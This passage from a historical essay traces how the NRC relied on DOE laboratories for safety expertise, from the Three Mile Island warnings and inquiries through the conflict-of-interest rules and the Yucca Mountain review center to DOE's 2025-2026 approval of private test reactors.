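Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority and a consultant to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, had reached a similar conclusion by calculation. He warned that after a small leak the pressurizer level might mislead the operators. In January 1978 the NRC's licensing staff made much the same point in a memorandum that mentioned Davis-Besse, but it went to other reviewers and not to operating plants. James Creswell, an NRC inspector in the Chicago office, spent months trying to interest his superiors in the Davis-Besse event. He finally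 met with two commissioners on March 22, 1979, six days before the accident.

These warnings are easy to pick out in hindsight. At the time they were a few documents among the thousands of reports and memoranda that reached the NRC each year, and none predicted an accident at a particular plant. But the agency had no systematic way of searching its reports for signs of danger, and Congress's auditors had criticized it for this before the accident.

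Other organizations, chiefly a manufacturer and a utility, held some of the relevant knowledge. The national laboratories played little part in the warnings, so giving the laboratories to the NRC would probably not have helped. By January 1978 the NRC already had the essential point in its own files.

### An experiment nine weeks too late

After the accident the NRC redirected LOFT to small leaks. On May 31, 1979, the Idaho team opened the reactor's relief valve and left it open, with almost no heat in the core and no emergency cooling. Leach and Linebarger report that the pressurizer level fell for 48 seconds and then climbed rapidly. After 73 seconds the gauge showed a full tank, and it stayed there for more than 20 minutes, although steam had formed in the main piping. The gauge also read too high because it did not allow for the temperature of the water.

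The NRC's January 1978 memorandum had associated the false level with a loop seal, a dip in the pipe below the pressurizer that can trap water. LOFT had no such dip, yet its pressurizer filled, which suggested that the problem could also occur in plants without that piping.

The team kept the data unprocessed for three weeks so that analysts could predict the outcome without seeing it. All the codes calculated the first drop in pressure accurately, but none calculated the pressure correctly over the longer term. Two versions of RELAP4 predicted a full pressurizer, while the newer RELAP5 and TRAC did not. Leach and Linebarger concluded that the codes needed more work before they could predict small leaks as well as large ones.

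The laboratories therefore lacked some knowledge about small leaks. But the NRC could have ordered this experiment before the accident. It needed only minor changes to the instruments and practically no nuclear heat, and LOFT had been running tests without nuclear heat since 1976. The NRC controlled the program and had chosen to study large breaks first, so it would probably have made the same choice if it had owned the reactor.

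The OECD LOFT Project reports 25 further tests of small leaks, routine disturbances and multiple failures. Idaho National Laboratory says that by December 1980 LOFT's managers had designed a series of tests to simulate the Three Mile Island accident.

### The laboratories during the crisis

Help from outside the NRC arrived on the first day of the accident, when a DOE team from Brookhaven National Laboratory was measuring radiation around the plant. NRC inspectors concluded that the zirconium cladding had reacted with steam and produced hydrogen. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the inspectors feared that a bubble of the gas would block the flow of cooling water.

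Over the weekend, staff at NRC headquarters developed a worse fear, that the bubble might explode and break open the reactor vessel. Radiation splits water into hydrogen and oxygen, and the bubble might explode if enough oxygen collected in it. The staff asked laboratories and contractors about the risk, and several early answers supported the fear. News of a possible explosion alarmed people around Harrisburg.

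By Sunday, April 1, other specialists, including some at the laboratories that design reactors for the Navy, had found the mistake. Operators of pressurized-water reactors routinely add hydrogen to the coolant to keep oxygen from building up. When the water contains plenty of dissolved hydrogen, oxygen recombines with it almost as soon as the oxygen forms, so there had never been a danger of an explosion in the vessel.

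This was the clearest case of too little expertise inside the NRC. Its senior staff did not know a fact familiar to reactor chemists, and at first they could not tell which outside answers to trust. The NRC took about two days to reach specialists elsewhere who did know it. Although that would be fast for a research question, it was slow for an emergency in which officials were considering an evacuation.

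### What the inquiries found

President Carter appointed the twelve-member President's Commission, known as the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. Physics Today's *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident* summarizes its main conclusion, that people had caused the accident more than equipment had. The commission blamed others besides the operators. It found serious faults in the operators' training, in the companies' management and at the NRC, which it considered unable to ensure an acceptable level of safety with its existing organization, staff and attitudes.

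Licensing reviews had left large gaps. Applicants had to analyze accidents in which one component failed, but not those in which two failed independently, as had happened at Three Mile Island. Reviewers also concentrated on equipment labeled "safety-related." Neither the relief valve nor the backup valve behind it carried this label, in each case because the other valve was there.

In its findings on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Kemeny commission also criticized the practice of calling a problem "generic" when it affected several plants, which meant an applicant did not have to solve it before receiving a license. The Kemeny commission would have accepted this if the NRC had set a firm procedure for resolving such problems, through its own research staff or the industry. It found instead that the label could be "a convenient way of postponing decision on a difficult question."

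The commission saw both this and the NRC's reluctance to apply new standards to older plants as remnants of the "old AEC attitude." The AEC's licensing staff had moved to the NRC and kept their habits.

The NRC ordered its own inquiry, led by the Washington lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, which reported in January 1980. Rogovin's group also thought management was a bigger problem than hardware, and described the NRC as "not managed at all." Its offices worked largely separately, and the five commissioners had little control over them. Both inquiries recommended replacing the commissioners with a single administrator. Carter kept the commission but gave its chairman more authority.

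The Kemeny report's *Commission Recommendations* called for a greater capacity for safety research, more attention to multiple failures and control room design, and closer coordination between the NRC's research and regulation. The agency did need new expertise, especially on how operators respond when dozens of alarms sound at once, a subject on which it had very few specialists. But more research would not have helped Creswell or the people who wrote the 1978 memorandum, because they already had a result and could not get the agency to act on it.

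Before the end of 1979, the NRC decided to create an office, separate from licensing, to study reports from operating plants for patterns. Its first director was Carlyle Michelson.

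## What happened when the laboratories' owner was also the applicant?

The DOE laboratories that advise the NRC usually have no direct stake in the outcome when a company applies for a reactor license, but when DOE itself needs a license, they work for the applicant. The NRC then has to find other experts or take advice from people whose main customer is DOE. DOE's plan to bury the country's nuclear waste, eventually at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, would have kept the NRC in this position for decades, so in 1987 the NRC paid a private institute to set up a separate research center.

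### DOE as an applicant

DOE rarely applied to the NRC for a license at first, because Congress had exempted most DOE facilities from licensing. The exceptions, set out in section 202 of the 1974 Act, were demonstration reactors and certain facilities that store high-level radioactive waste.

In *Organizational Conflict of Interest Regarding Department of Energy Laboratories* (1998), L. Joseph Callan, the NRC's executive director for operations and senior staff official, explained to the agency's commissioners why these exceptions caused trouble. He pointed out that DOE could control all the work at its laboratories, including work that helped the NRC regulate DOE. For example, the company that ran DOE's Pacific Northwest Laboratory needed DOE's approval for anything it did for outsiders. If the NRC asked that laboratory to review a DOE application, DOE itself would approve and monitor the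 review. DOE could also give the laboratory conflicting work of its own at any time.

The Clinch River breeder, a demonstration reactor planned for a site near Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was an early example. ERDA and later DOE sponsored it with the Tennessee Valley Authority and a group of utilities, and the NRC began its review in 1975. President Carter opposed the project because he feared that breeders would help spread nuclear weapons, and the NRC suspended the review in 1977. The NRC resumed the review under President Reagan, but Congress ended the project's funding in 1983, before the NRC issued a construction permit.

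Most American experts on breeder safety worked for DOE's laboratories and contractors. The NRC did not create a separate organization to review Clinch River and relied on Los Alamos, a DOE laboratory, to help assess how violent a core accident might be. This was a conflict of interest by ordinary standards, but it concerned one reactor of a type nobody else in the country was trying to license. The waste repository would involve more experts for much longer.

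### The conflict-of-interest rules

In November 1978, before the Clinch River review resumed, Congress added section 170A to the Atomic Energy Act to address such conflicts. The section, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Conflicts of interest relating to contracts and other arrangements* (2017), applies to anyone who wants to do research or provide technical advice for the NRC. They must first disclose any relationship that might prevent "impartial, technically sound, or objective assistance" and anything that might give them an unfair competitive advantage.

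The NRC may sign the contract if it finds that a conflict is unlikely, or if it can avoid the conflict by adding conditions. Otherwise, it may still sign if it determines that the contract is in the best interests of the United States and includes conditions to reduce the conflict. NRC staff call this a waiver. According to Callan, the executive director could grant one when the work was vital and nobody without a conflict could do it satisfactorily.

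In 1998 the NRC had no separate conflict-of-interest rules for DOE's laboratories, so it applied the ones it had written for commercial contractors. Under Callan's strict interpretation, no DOE laboratory could review any part of a DOE license application, or advise the NRC on a regulation that applied to DOE, even if the advice concerned someone else. For instance, if DOE's research reactors had come under the NRC's rules, a DOE laboratory could not have helped the NRC apply those rules to a university's reactor without a waiver.

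The laboratories could still do most of what the NRC asked, including research on commercial power reactors, training, and examinations for reactor operators. They could also collect data on a disputed subject, as long as they did not analyze it.

In 2005, Congress loosened the law to let the NRC hire DOE, or the operator of a DOE facility, despite a conflict of interest that the NRC cannot reduce, as long as it finds "adequate justification." The exception does not cover other contractors, such as small engineering firms, although the conflicts of DOE's laboratories can be more serious. The likely reason is that the NRC can usually replace an engineering firm.

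### A separate center for the waste repository

In the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, Congress told DOE to find a site and build an underground repository there for used reactor fuel and other high-level waste. It told the NRC to decide whether to license the repository. NRC staff expected preparation and licensing to take 20 to 25 years.

In 1985 the staff warned the commissioners that they might not have suitable advisers for that long. DOE controlled the national laboratories and was already paying the best qualified of them for repository work. The NRC's commercial contractors were also competing for DOE's waste contracts and winning larger ones than the NRC could offer. The staff thought a licensing board would probably apply a strict conflict-of-interest standard. If it did, opponents of the repository could discredit the NRC's technical case by showing that its advisers also worked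 for the applicant.

The commissioners chose to create a federally funded research and development center. This is a private organization that does long-term research for a government sponsor, gets at least 70 percent of its money from the government, and has unusually close access to government data and staff. *Road to NRC's Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses*, a conference paper from before the award, calls the effort to set it up "long and arduous." In October 1987 the NRC signed a contract with Southwest Research Institute, a nonprofit in San Antonio, Texas, which established the Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses. Two months later Congress directed DOE to study only one site, Yucca Mountain.

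The NRC was the center's only sponsor and controlled what work it could do for others. Before each contract renewal, the NRC had to review whether it still needed the center, whether someone else could do the work, and whether the center was still objective and efficient. Most of the money came from the Nuclear Waste Fund, which nuclear utilities financed to cover the cost of disposal, so the center did not have to compete with reactor safety research for the NRC's general budget.

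The contracts were large for an agency that bought most of its research in small projects. The 2002 contract was worth $86.2 million, according to NRC's award notice, *Operation of the Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses* (2002). As DOE was preparing its application, Southwest Research Institute (2007) announced a five-year renewal worth $123 million, or almost $25 million a year.

### Who could review DOE's storage plans?

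The center soon proved useful for more than the repository. DOE had taken the damaged fuel from the Three Mile Island accident to its Idaho laboratory, and in the 1990s it applied for an NRC license to build a dry storage facility there. NRC staff asked Pacific Northwest Laboratory to help with the safety review. In January 1997 the laboratory disclosed that it was advising DOE on dry storage of used fuel, although it had not worked on this facility.

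The NRC staff turned to Oak Ridge for the environmental review of the same facility. Subsidiaries of Lockheed Martin ran both the Oak Ridge and Idaho laboratories, so one part of the company would have helped the NRC assess another part's project. Oak Ridge said the employees it would assign had no direct connection with the Idaho work. However, some Oak Ridge staff had reviewed DOE's general environmental study of used fuel, which the NRC's advisers would have to evaluate.

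DOE had also asked the NRC to approve a system for moving used fuel between containers, and the NRC's staff again proposed Pacific Northwest for the work. The NRC's lawyers saw potential conflicts of interest in all three assignments, and the agency sent the work to the center in San Antonio. Callan reported that handling such cases one at a time had delayed the start of the work.

He raised the subject in 1998 because these cases might have become common. The NRC and DOE had just begun a pilot program to find out whether the NRC should regulate DOE's nuclear facilities in general. If it did, DOE's laboratories would have to follow many of the rules they advised the NRC on.

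Callan compared four responses: more waivers, a change in the law, a new or larger center, and a DOE laboratory that took orders only from the NRC. He favored a dedicated center as long as the NRC regulated only a few DOE activities. Its staff could build knowledge over many years, and the NRC could keep them from taking conflicting work. But a center was impractical for research that required hot cells, the shielded rooms where technicians handle highly radioactive material by remote control. The NRC used hot cells at two DOE laboratories and shared the operating costs with DOE. Callan estimated that building and starting up replacements would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

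The NRC had used Oak Ridge's computer code SCALE for nearly twenty years to check containers for used fuel. By 1998 the code had 250,000 lines, and nobody outside Oak Ridge knew both the program and the physics behind it as well as the laboratory did. The NRC was concerned about using SCALE to check a DOE application while DOE employed the same laboratory.

The staff then looked for other suppliers. Travers (1999), in a follow-up also titled *Organizational Conflict of Interest Regarding Department of Energy Laboratories*, reported on 28 technical areas in which wider regulation of DOE could create conflicts. The NRC advertised for alternatives and received 215 statements from 72 companies and universities. It found capable suppliers for 24 of the areas.

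In seven of the 24 areas, however, every capable supplier had a potential conflict of its own. That left only 17 of the original 28 areas with at least one capable supplier that had no apparent conflict. In criticality safety, the prevention of accidental chain reactions, all the firms that replied could do the work, but all had done extensive work at DOE's nuclear sites. Many of the firms that offered to help with waste disposal had fewer than 100 employees, so one NRC project might have occupied a whole firm.

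The NRC found no alternative to DOE's laboratories in four areas: digital control systems, fire protection, radiation damage, and fuel behavior. It still lacked an alternative for fuel behavior a quarter of a century after the emergency cooling hearing. The search covered only organizations that answered the notice, so it may have missed some.

Travers proposed to keep using waivers, and suggested that if waivers proved inadequate, the NRC could expand the center or ask Congress to change the law. Congress never gave the NRC general authority over DOE's facilities, so the many conflicts that had been expected did not occur.

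### What the center did for Yucca Mountain

In June 2008, DOE applied for a license to build the Yucca Mountain repository. By then the center had spent two decades preparing. Its scientists had joined NRC staff in technical discussions with DOE and had helped develop a computer model of how radioactive material might escape from the repository over many thousands of years. The NRC could use this model to check DOE's calculations independently.

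According to *Independent, Objective, and Transparent Regulatory Decision Making*, a 2009 conference abstract, the center's earth scientists and engineers reviewed the application with the NRC's staff. They also reviewed the evidence opponents submitted. The center screened these experts for conflicts of interest beforehand.

The Obama administration tried to withdraw the application in 2010, and the NRC stopped its review the following year. A federal appeals court ordered the agency to resume in 2013, and the staff completed its safety report in January 2015. The staff concluded that DOE had met most of the requirements but had not secured the necessary rights to land and water. The commissioners did not decide whether to issue the license.

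This is good evidence that a regulator can review a major government project without relying on the applicant's laboratories. It is weaker evidence about whether the center's advice was better than the laboratories' would have been. Opponents never got to cross-examine the NRC's technical case in a full hearing, the test that had worried the staff in 1985.

### When the project stalled

The NRC received its last money from the Nuclear Waste Fund in fiscal year 2011. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of NRC's Oversight of the Agency's Federally Funded Research and Development Center Contract* (2018) reports that the NRC could have spent up to $75.8 million on the center's main contract, which covered waste management, between September 2012 and March 2018. It spent $25.1 million, or about $4.6 million a year.

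To keep the center's experts, the NRC let its other offices hire them without competitive bidding. Its lawyers relied on an exception in federal purchasing rules that allows agencies to preserve essential research skills. The center reviewed earthquake safety after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, assessed the environmental effects of uranium processing, and worked on fire protection at nuclear plants. From December 2013 to March 2018 this work brought in another $13.4 million, and after 2016 it exceeded the center's waste work.

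The 2018 contracts allowed up to $57 million over five years. About $30 million of that was to come from the Nuclear Waste Fund, from which the NRC had received nothing since 2011. The rest came to about $5.4 million a year, less than a quarter of the annual value of the 2007 contract even before adjusting for inflation.

In October 2021, Southwest Research Institute told the NRC that it had run the center at a loss for several years. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Oversight* (2023), which examined the center's contract, the institute put its losses at $600,000 in fiscal 2021 and $1.5 million in fiscal 2022. It also claimed that the NRC owed it $599,414 for 89 completed tasks, some of them a decade old. The NRC had asked the institute to hold back its final invoices because the agency had too few staff to process them.

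The NRC negotiated cost reductions and renewed the contract in March 2023 for one year, with options to extend it to March 2028. The NRC's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff Observation of the Calendar Year 2024 Center* quality audit describes the center as still supporting NRC staff.

The center has also looked for customers elsewhere. Southwest Research Institute's brochure *Engineering and Technical Support for Risk-informed License Applications* advertises the center's help to "nuclear facility operators and regulators." This makes financial sense, but the NRC regulates those operators, so working for them could bring back the problem the center was supposed to solve. In 1998 Callan had considered the NRC's control over the center's outside work one of the center's main advantages.

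### What the auditors examined

In a 2010 audit, the NRC's inspector general checked how the agency applies the conflict-of-interest rules to DOE's laboratories. The auditors randomly sampled 37 agreements with the laboratories, about a fifth of those then active, and found evidence in 35 of the files that someone had considered conflicts of interest. Six agreements involved a potential conflict. Project managers had obtained waivers for three of these and resolved the other three.

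The other two files were incomplete. One had the NRC's standard question about conflicts but no answer from the laboratory, and the other was missing the laboratory's proposal. Overall, the auditors concluded that the NRC was complying with section 170A.

They were less satisfied with the reasons for choosing a DOE laboratory. Of 38 written justifications, 20 did not convincingly show why a laboratory was better than a company, and 32 gave no sign that anyone had considered what companies could do. The NRC may therefore have been using the laboratories partly out of habit, and a waiver is harder to defend if nobody has looked for an adviser without a conflict.

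The 2018 and 2023 audits of the center concerned management and billing. In 2018, the auditors found that the institute's invoices did not state the hourly rates it charged, and that the NRC had paid the invoices anyway. One official in charge of a task did not know which of the center's two contracts covered it.

The inspector general's main findings in these three audits included no case of biased or withheld advice. This is only weak evidence that the advice was sound, because the auditors were checking procedures and bills. A laboratory might leave an awkward test out of a proposal or understate the doubts about a result, and the paperwork would look normal. The censorship of the Semiscale reports, for example, came to light only because an Aerojet manager testified about it.

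### Laboratories with reactor companies as clients

Commercial work has joined DOE as a source of these conflicts. The laboratories were already expanding into it in the late 1990s, partly because Congress wanted DOE to transfer government technology to industry. Callan reported that commercial projects were competing with the NRC's for the laboratories' attention. The utilities' research organization had recently asked Oak Ridge to calculate how neutrons travel, and Callan thought companies might request analyses to support their license applications. The laboratories had turned down similar requests in the past.

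DOE now encourages this kind of work. Since 2016 it has given vouchers for research at its laboratories to companies developing new reactors. It has also agreed to share the cost of demonstration reactors with the developers TerraPower and X-energy. The laboratories also write computer codes for the new reactor types, and the NRC can use these codes as well as developers. The NRC may therefore consult a laboratory about a reactor that the laboratory helped a company design.

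Section 170A also covers this situation. The inspector general's 2010 report gives a very similar example of a possible conflict, in which a laboratory advises the NRC on a technical subject while consulting on it for a company the NRC regulates. The 2005 exception is not limited to cases where DOE is the applicant, so the NRC could also use it to hire a laboratory that has a reactor company as a client.

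These conflicts are easier to manage than the ones at Yucca Mountain. If Idaho has worked on a company's fuel, the NRC can ask Oak Ridge to review it. Switching between DOE laboratories would not have removed the conflict at Yucca Mountain, because DOE was the applicant and owned them all. Switching also helps less if DOE is paying for part of a reactor, because the department then wants the project to succeed whichever laboratory reviews it. It doesn't help if only one laboratory has the right equipment or staff who understand the code.

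### Shared or separate?

Sharing is easiest to justify for equipment. A second set of hot cells would cost the public a great deal and sit idle much of the time. Private hot cells would not necessarily be more independent, since the NRC would license their operators. Sharing also gives the NRC access to specialists who stay current because they work for several customers. The NRC alone might not need an expert on radiation damage often enough to employ one full time.

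The case against sharing the laboratories is strongest when the work requires judgment. An applicant should not be able to approve, monitor or crowd out the review of its own application, as DOE could at its laboratories. Even if the scientists are honest, the public cannot easily confirm it, and Callan warned that frequent waivers could damage the NRC's credibility.

The center suited Yucca Mountain because the review depended mainly on people and computer models, and because a dedicated fund paid for them. The center could not have tested irradiated fuel. For that work, the NRC could have a DOE laboratory take the measurements and someone else interpret them, much as Callan's rules already allowed. The NRC could then use DOE's equipment without also depending on DOE's conclusions, although some conflict would remain because whoever runs an experiment influences what it measures.

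It is hard to keep independent interpreters employed between large applications. The NRC had such a group in San Antonio, but within about a decade of the last payment from the waste fund, the group was losing money and selling its services to the industry.

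## How far has the separation lasted?

The separation Congress made in 1974 is still in place in law. The NRC is an independent commission, and DOE cannot license a commercial nuclear plant. But DOE has always judged the safety of most of its own reactors, and since 2025 it has also approved test reactors that private companies build and pay for. New NRC rules make it easier for those companies to reuse DOE's safety work when they apply for commercial licenses.

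### Why the NRC stayed outside the Department of Energy

ERDA was less than two years old when the Ford administration drew up plans to replace it. In December 1976 Elliot Richardson, the secretary of commerce, and James Lynn, the budget director, recommended a Department of Energy built mainly from three agencies: ERDA, the Federal Energy Administration, which controlled oil prices, and the Federal Power Commission, which regulated natural gas and electricity. Their memorandum is in Cavanaugh's *Department of Energy* (1977), a file from the Ford White House.

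Richardson and Lynn also considered adding the NRC. They thought a single department could decide on nuclear plant sites faster and regulate nuclear power on a more comparable basis with its competitors. It would also give the President control over nuclear exports. But many people would see the move as a deliberate attempt to weaken safety in favor of energy development. They wrote that tampering with the NRC's independence "would seriously undermine public acceptance of nuclear power at this time." They also feared that a fight over the NRC could defeat the whole reorganization.

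Their main argument was about winning support for nuclear power. They claimed that the public would expect an energy department to regulate reactors badly, not that the department would actually do so. During his campaign, Jimmy Carter had proposed moving one minor NRC duty, an antitrust check on license applicants, to his own version of the department. Lynn advised Ford against moving even that duty.

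Richardson and Lynn were less cautious about the Federal Power Commission. A briefing in the Ford Library lists a possible conflict between regulation and promotion among the central issues in organizing energy agencies. The two men's answer for gas and electricity was to let a political appointee make the general rules, while administrative law judges and an appeals board decided individual cases.

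Carter sent Congress his own bill on March 1, 1977. In his *Department of Energy Remarks Outlining Proposed Legislation To Create the Department* (1977), he complained that more than fifty federal agencies shared responsibility for energy policy. His energy adviser, James Schlesinger, who had chaired the AEC during much of the emergency cooling hearing, explained the details to reporters.

The decision to leave the NRC outside the Department of Energy (DOE) "caused little debate in the Congress," according to *The Relationship Between DOE and FERC* (Grenier and Clark, 1980). Congress argued instead about gas and electricity. Carter wanted the secretary of energy to take over the Federal Power Commission's powers, but the Senate did not want one person both proposing and setting prices. Congress gave most of those powers to a new Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which was part of DOE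 but did not take orders from the secretary. Congress was applying the idea behind the 1974 split to other kinds of energy.

The *Department of Energy Organization Act* became law on August 4, 1977, and DOE opened on October 1 with ERDA's laboratories and weapons programs. The Act made DOE responsible for managing nuclear waste but stated that this gave the department none of the NRC's regulatory functions.

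### Plans to abolish both agencies

The accident at Three Mile Island put the NRC's future in doubt. The Kemeny commission's *Commission Recommendations* called for a new independent agency, headed by a single administrator whose long term would not coincide with the President's. So even the NRC's harshest official critics wanted the regulator to stay separate from DOE.

Carter chose to repair the existing agency. In his *Message of the President* (1980), he said the accident had revealed serious shortcomings in the NRC's ability to respond to a crisis, and his reorganization plan strengthened the agency's management. Six weeks later he amended the plan to give the five commissioners a greater role in choosing senior officials. In his *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Message to the Congress Transmitting Amendments to Reorganization Plan* (1980), he said he wanted better management while "preserving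 the advantages of the Commission form."

The next threat was to DOE. In December 1981, President Reagan announced that he would divide the department's responsibilities between Interior and Commerce (Reagan Library, 1981). He sent Congress a bill the following May. In his *Message to the Congress Transmitting Proposed Federal Energy Reorganization Legislation* (1982), he justified it by a commitment to rely more on the market, and in remarks the same day he said that defense and research would go to Commerce (Reagan Library, 1982).

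The plan would have moved the promotional side without reuniting it with the regulator. The draft *Federal Energy Reorganization Act of 1982* (Reagan Library, 1982) transferred DOE's duties under the Atomic Energy Act to the secretary of commerce. It listed the sections of the 1974 Act that concerned ERDA but omitted those establishing the NRC. The NRC would presumably have kept buying research from the same laboratories, with a different department in charge of them.

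Congress did not pass the bill, and accounts differ on why. Oil & Gas Journal's *Administration congressional majority view DOE as a candidate for dismantling* reports that the administration gave up because the Congressional Budget Office expected little saving. Heritage Foundation's *It's Time to Merge the Departments of Energy and Interior* attributes the failure to congressional committees, which did not want to lose their authority over energy programs. The plan also drew criticism from people who wanted a smaller government. Heritage Foundation's *Reagan's Fading Energy Agenda* objected that it would merely transfer programs intact to Commerce.

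The idea of abolishing the Department of Energy survived the bill's failure. GAO's *Information on the Proposed Transfer of the Department of Energy's Functions* (October 1983) still described the effects of a move to Commerce, and noted that nuclear weapons would remain under civilian control. By the time House Republicans tried again in 1995, the laboratories had become a political reason to keep the department. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported opposition from Republicans whose states depended on DOE programs, including Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico, the home of Los Alamos.

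*Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), a joint history by the NRC's and DOE's historians, ends in the early 1980s with both agencies intact. The separation lasted partly because neither side's critics were trying to undo it.

### The reactors DOE approves itself

The 1974 Act did not separate promotion from regulation at most of the government's own reactors. DOE paid for them, decided what they were for, and judged whether they were safe. This had a practical justification at some reactors. LOFT, for example, existed to undergo accidents, so rules for commercial power plants would have suited it badly. But critics had objected to the same combination of roles in the AEC.

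The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, raised the problem before DOE existed. Its *Commercial Nuclear Fuel Facilities Need Better Security* (1977) recommended that Congress provide for independent assessments of ERDA's nuclear facilities. Congress could give the NRC authority over the facilities or have it assess ERDA's programs periodically. If ERDA kept the job, GAO wanted the head of oversight to have a fixed term and clear responsibilities, so that the development staff could not easily sideline that person.

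In the second half of the 1980s, serious safety and environmental problems came to light across DOE's weapons plants, which had operated in secrecy and relied heavily on contractors. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to review safety at these sites, but it left DOE in charge. The board can make recommendations to the secretary of energy, but it does not license anything. A trial of NRC regulation at DOE sites in the late 1990s did not lead to a general change in the law.

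For decades this exception mattered little to the commercial industry, because DOE used it mainly for government facilities. It became much more important when the White House wanted companies to test new reactors quickly.

### New orders for the NRC

Congress was the first to tell the NRC to pay more attention to the benefits of nuclear power. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the agency to revise its mission statement. The NRC still had to protect public health and safety, but also regulate efficiently, without unnecessarily limiting the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. In the statement it adopted in January 2025, the NRC said it protects the public by "enabling" the safe use and deployment of nuclear technology.

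The ADVANCE Act moved the NRC a little closer to the AEC's dual mandate, though the two mandates are quite different. The AEC ran a program to get reactors built and gave companies free research. The Act gave the NRC no such program, and it is fair to ask a regulator not to impose costs that do nothing for safety. But people often disagree, as they did in the 1950s, about which precautions are unnecessary.

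President Trump went further in February 2025 with an executive order that required independent agencies, including the NRC, to submit their regulatory decisions to the White House before making them final (Stein, *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate*). In May he signed four orders on nuclear energy. One, Executive Order 14300, required the NRC to rewrite its regulations and to decide on new reactors within 18 months and on license renewals within 12. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026), the order enforces these deadlines by limiting the fees the NRC can recover, so a late review costs the agency money.

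In June 2025 the White House abruptly dismissed NRC Commissioner Christopher Hanson, a Democratic appointee whose term ran until 2029. Around the same time, an official of the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, reportedly said the NRC would "rubberstamp" designs DOE had already approved. Members of Congress and former NRC commissioners and staff warned that this could politicize safety oversight.

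Stein, who writes for a journal that favors nuclear development, thinks much of the debate misunderstands the NRC. In his view, it must be independent of the industry and able to carry out its legal duties, but it has never been fully independent of the rest of the government. Congress and the budget office have indeed always influenced it. But the AEC's record on emergency cooling suggests that pressure from inside the government can distort safety decisions as much as pressure from companies.

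Trump named Ho Nieh chairman of the NRC in January 2026, replacing David Wright. The next month, the agency announced a reorganization that would combine licensing and inspection in three programs, for new reactors, operating reactors, and nuclear materials and waste. On July 1 it proposed a 553-page rule that would change, among other things, how companies site, build and operate plants. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* quotes Nieh's argument that the regulations "have not kept pace with new technologies and our energy needs."

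The agency was losing staff while it made these changes. FedScoop reports above-normal attrition and cuts across the workforce, with more cuts planned for fiscal 2027. At the congressional hearing in May, Commissioner Crowell warned that the agency would eventually ask its remaining staff to do more than they could. Senators at the hearing worried that reviewers would skip steps.

Outsiders will also have less time and material to challenge a license. In November 2026 the NRC published new rules for contested hearings, with firm completion dates. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that the NRC's staff will no longer have to produce a hearing file, and that other participants can withhold nonpublic drafts and certain internal communications. In the emergency cooling hearing, internal memoranda revealed that some of the AEC's reviewers doubted its criteria. However,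 the NRC dropped a proposal to limit representation by people who are not lawyers, such as Daniel Ford in 1972.

The same month's rule on the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards ends the committee's regular reviews of NRC research. According to The Vanguard USA, the NRC will also no longer have to send the committee applications to renew licenses. The committee will lose its right to recommend a new regulation and receive an answer within 90 days. Its chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the rule as consistent with the committee's job of advising on new technologies. The committee must have at least seven members and has recently had nine, although the law allows fifteen.

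### Private reactors without an NRC license

Executive Order 14301, also from May 2025, required DOE to set up a pilot program for test reactors outside the national laboratories. The goal was for at least three to reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by July 4, 2026. In August 2025, DOE chose 11 projects from 10 companies. The Vanguard USA's *Last Energy's Texas pilot reactor clears DOE safety analysis* (2026) reports that each company must pay to design, build, operate and dismantle its own reactor.

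A company in the program first signs a partnership agreement with DOE, and the two sides then agree on how to design the reactor safely. The company submits a preliminary safety analysis and later a final one, which describes in detail how it will operate the reactor. After a last review to check that the plant and its staff are ready, DOE can authorize startup.

The work went much faster than most people expected. Antares Nuclear's Mark-0 reached criticality at Idaho National Laboratory on June 4, 2026. Reactors built by Valar Atomics, Deployable Energy and Aalo Atomics had also reached criticality by July 4. Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026) counts seven new designs by late November, two of which ran at a federal research center in Nevada, outside DOE's pilot programs.

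DOE said it had exceeded the July goal, but three of the first four reactors were at the Idaho laboratory, and only Valar's, in Utah, was clearly outside the national laboratories. Oklo's Groves-1, which followed in August near Lockhart, Texas, stands on private land. In November Oklo announced that DOE had cleared the reactor for unrestricted operation, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE Clears Oklo's Groves-1 Test Reactor for Operations* (2026).

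Supporters say the program fills a gap. Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors* argues that nuclear companies have too often gone straight from small experiments to a full-scale commercial plant, where problems are most expensive to fix. A test reactor lets them find those problems earlier. In Fox News' *Antares reaches reactor criticality under Trump pilot program, marking major nuclear milestone* (2026), Ted Garrish, DOE's assistant secretary for nuclear energy, says skeptics had not believed anyone could reach criticality in less than a year.

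DOE also knows a great deal about these technologies. Antares used a fuel made of tiny coated uranium particles, whose specification DOE had spent decades developing. The fuel's manufacturer, BWXT, said in Rigzone's *Antares Successfully Tests Nuclear Microreactor* that this work had helped Antares finish sooner. DOE's reviewers can consult the people who ran the original experiments, while the NRC usually has to pay to consult them.

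DOE was both judging the reactors and trying to meet a public deadline for starting them, so a delay for safety reasons would have counted against its own program. The AEC had the same conflict of interest on a much larger scale.

The early results are also a weak test of DOE's judgment. Many of the reactors ran at very low or zero power, so they produced little heat and few of the radioactive fragments that make an accident dangerous. Antares has taken Mark-0 apart to make room for a successor, which it plans to run at full electrical power for six months in 2027.

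Two harder cases are coming. In October 2026 DOE approved the safety analysis for Radiant's one-megawatt Kaleidos, the first such analysis in the industry to cover full-power operation. The same month it approved the analysis for Last Energy's pilot in Bryan, Texas, which uses the full-scale core of the company's 20-megawatt commercial design. Both companies still needed to pass the final readiness review in late November.

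### How much of DOE's work can the NRC reuse?

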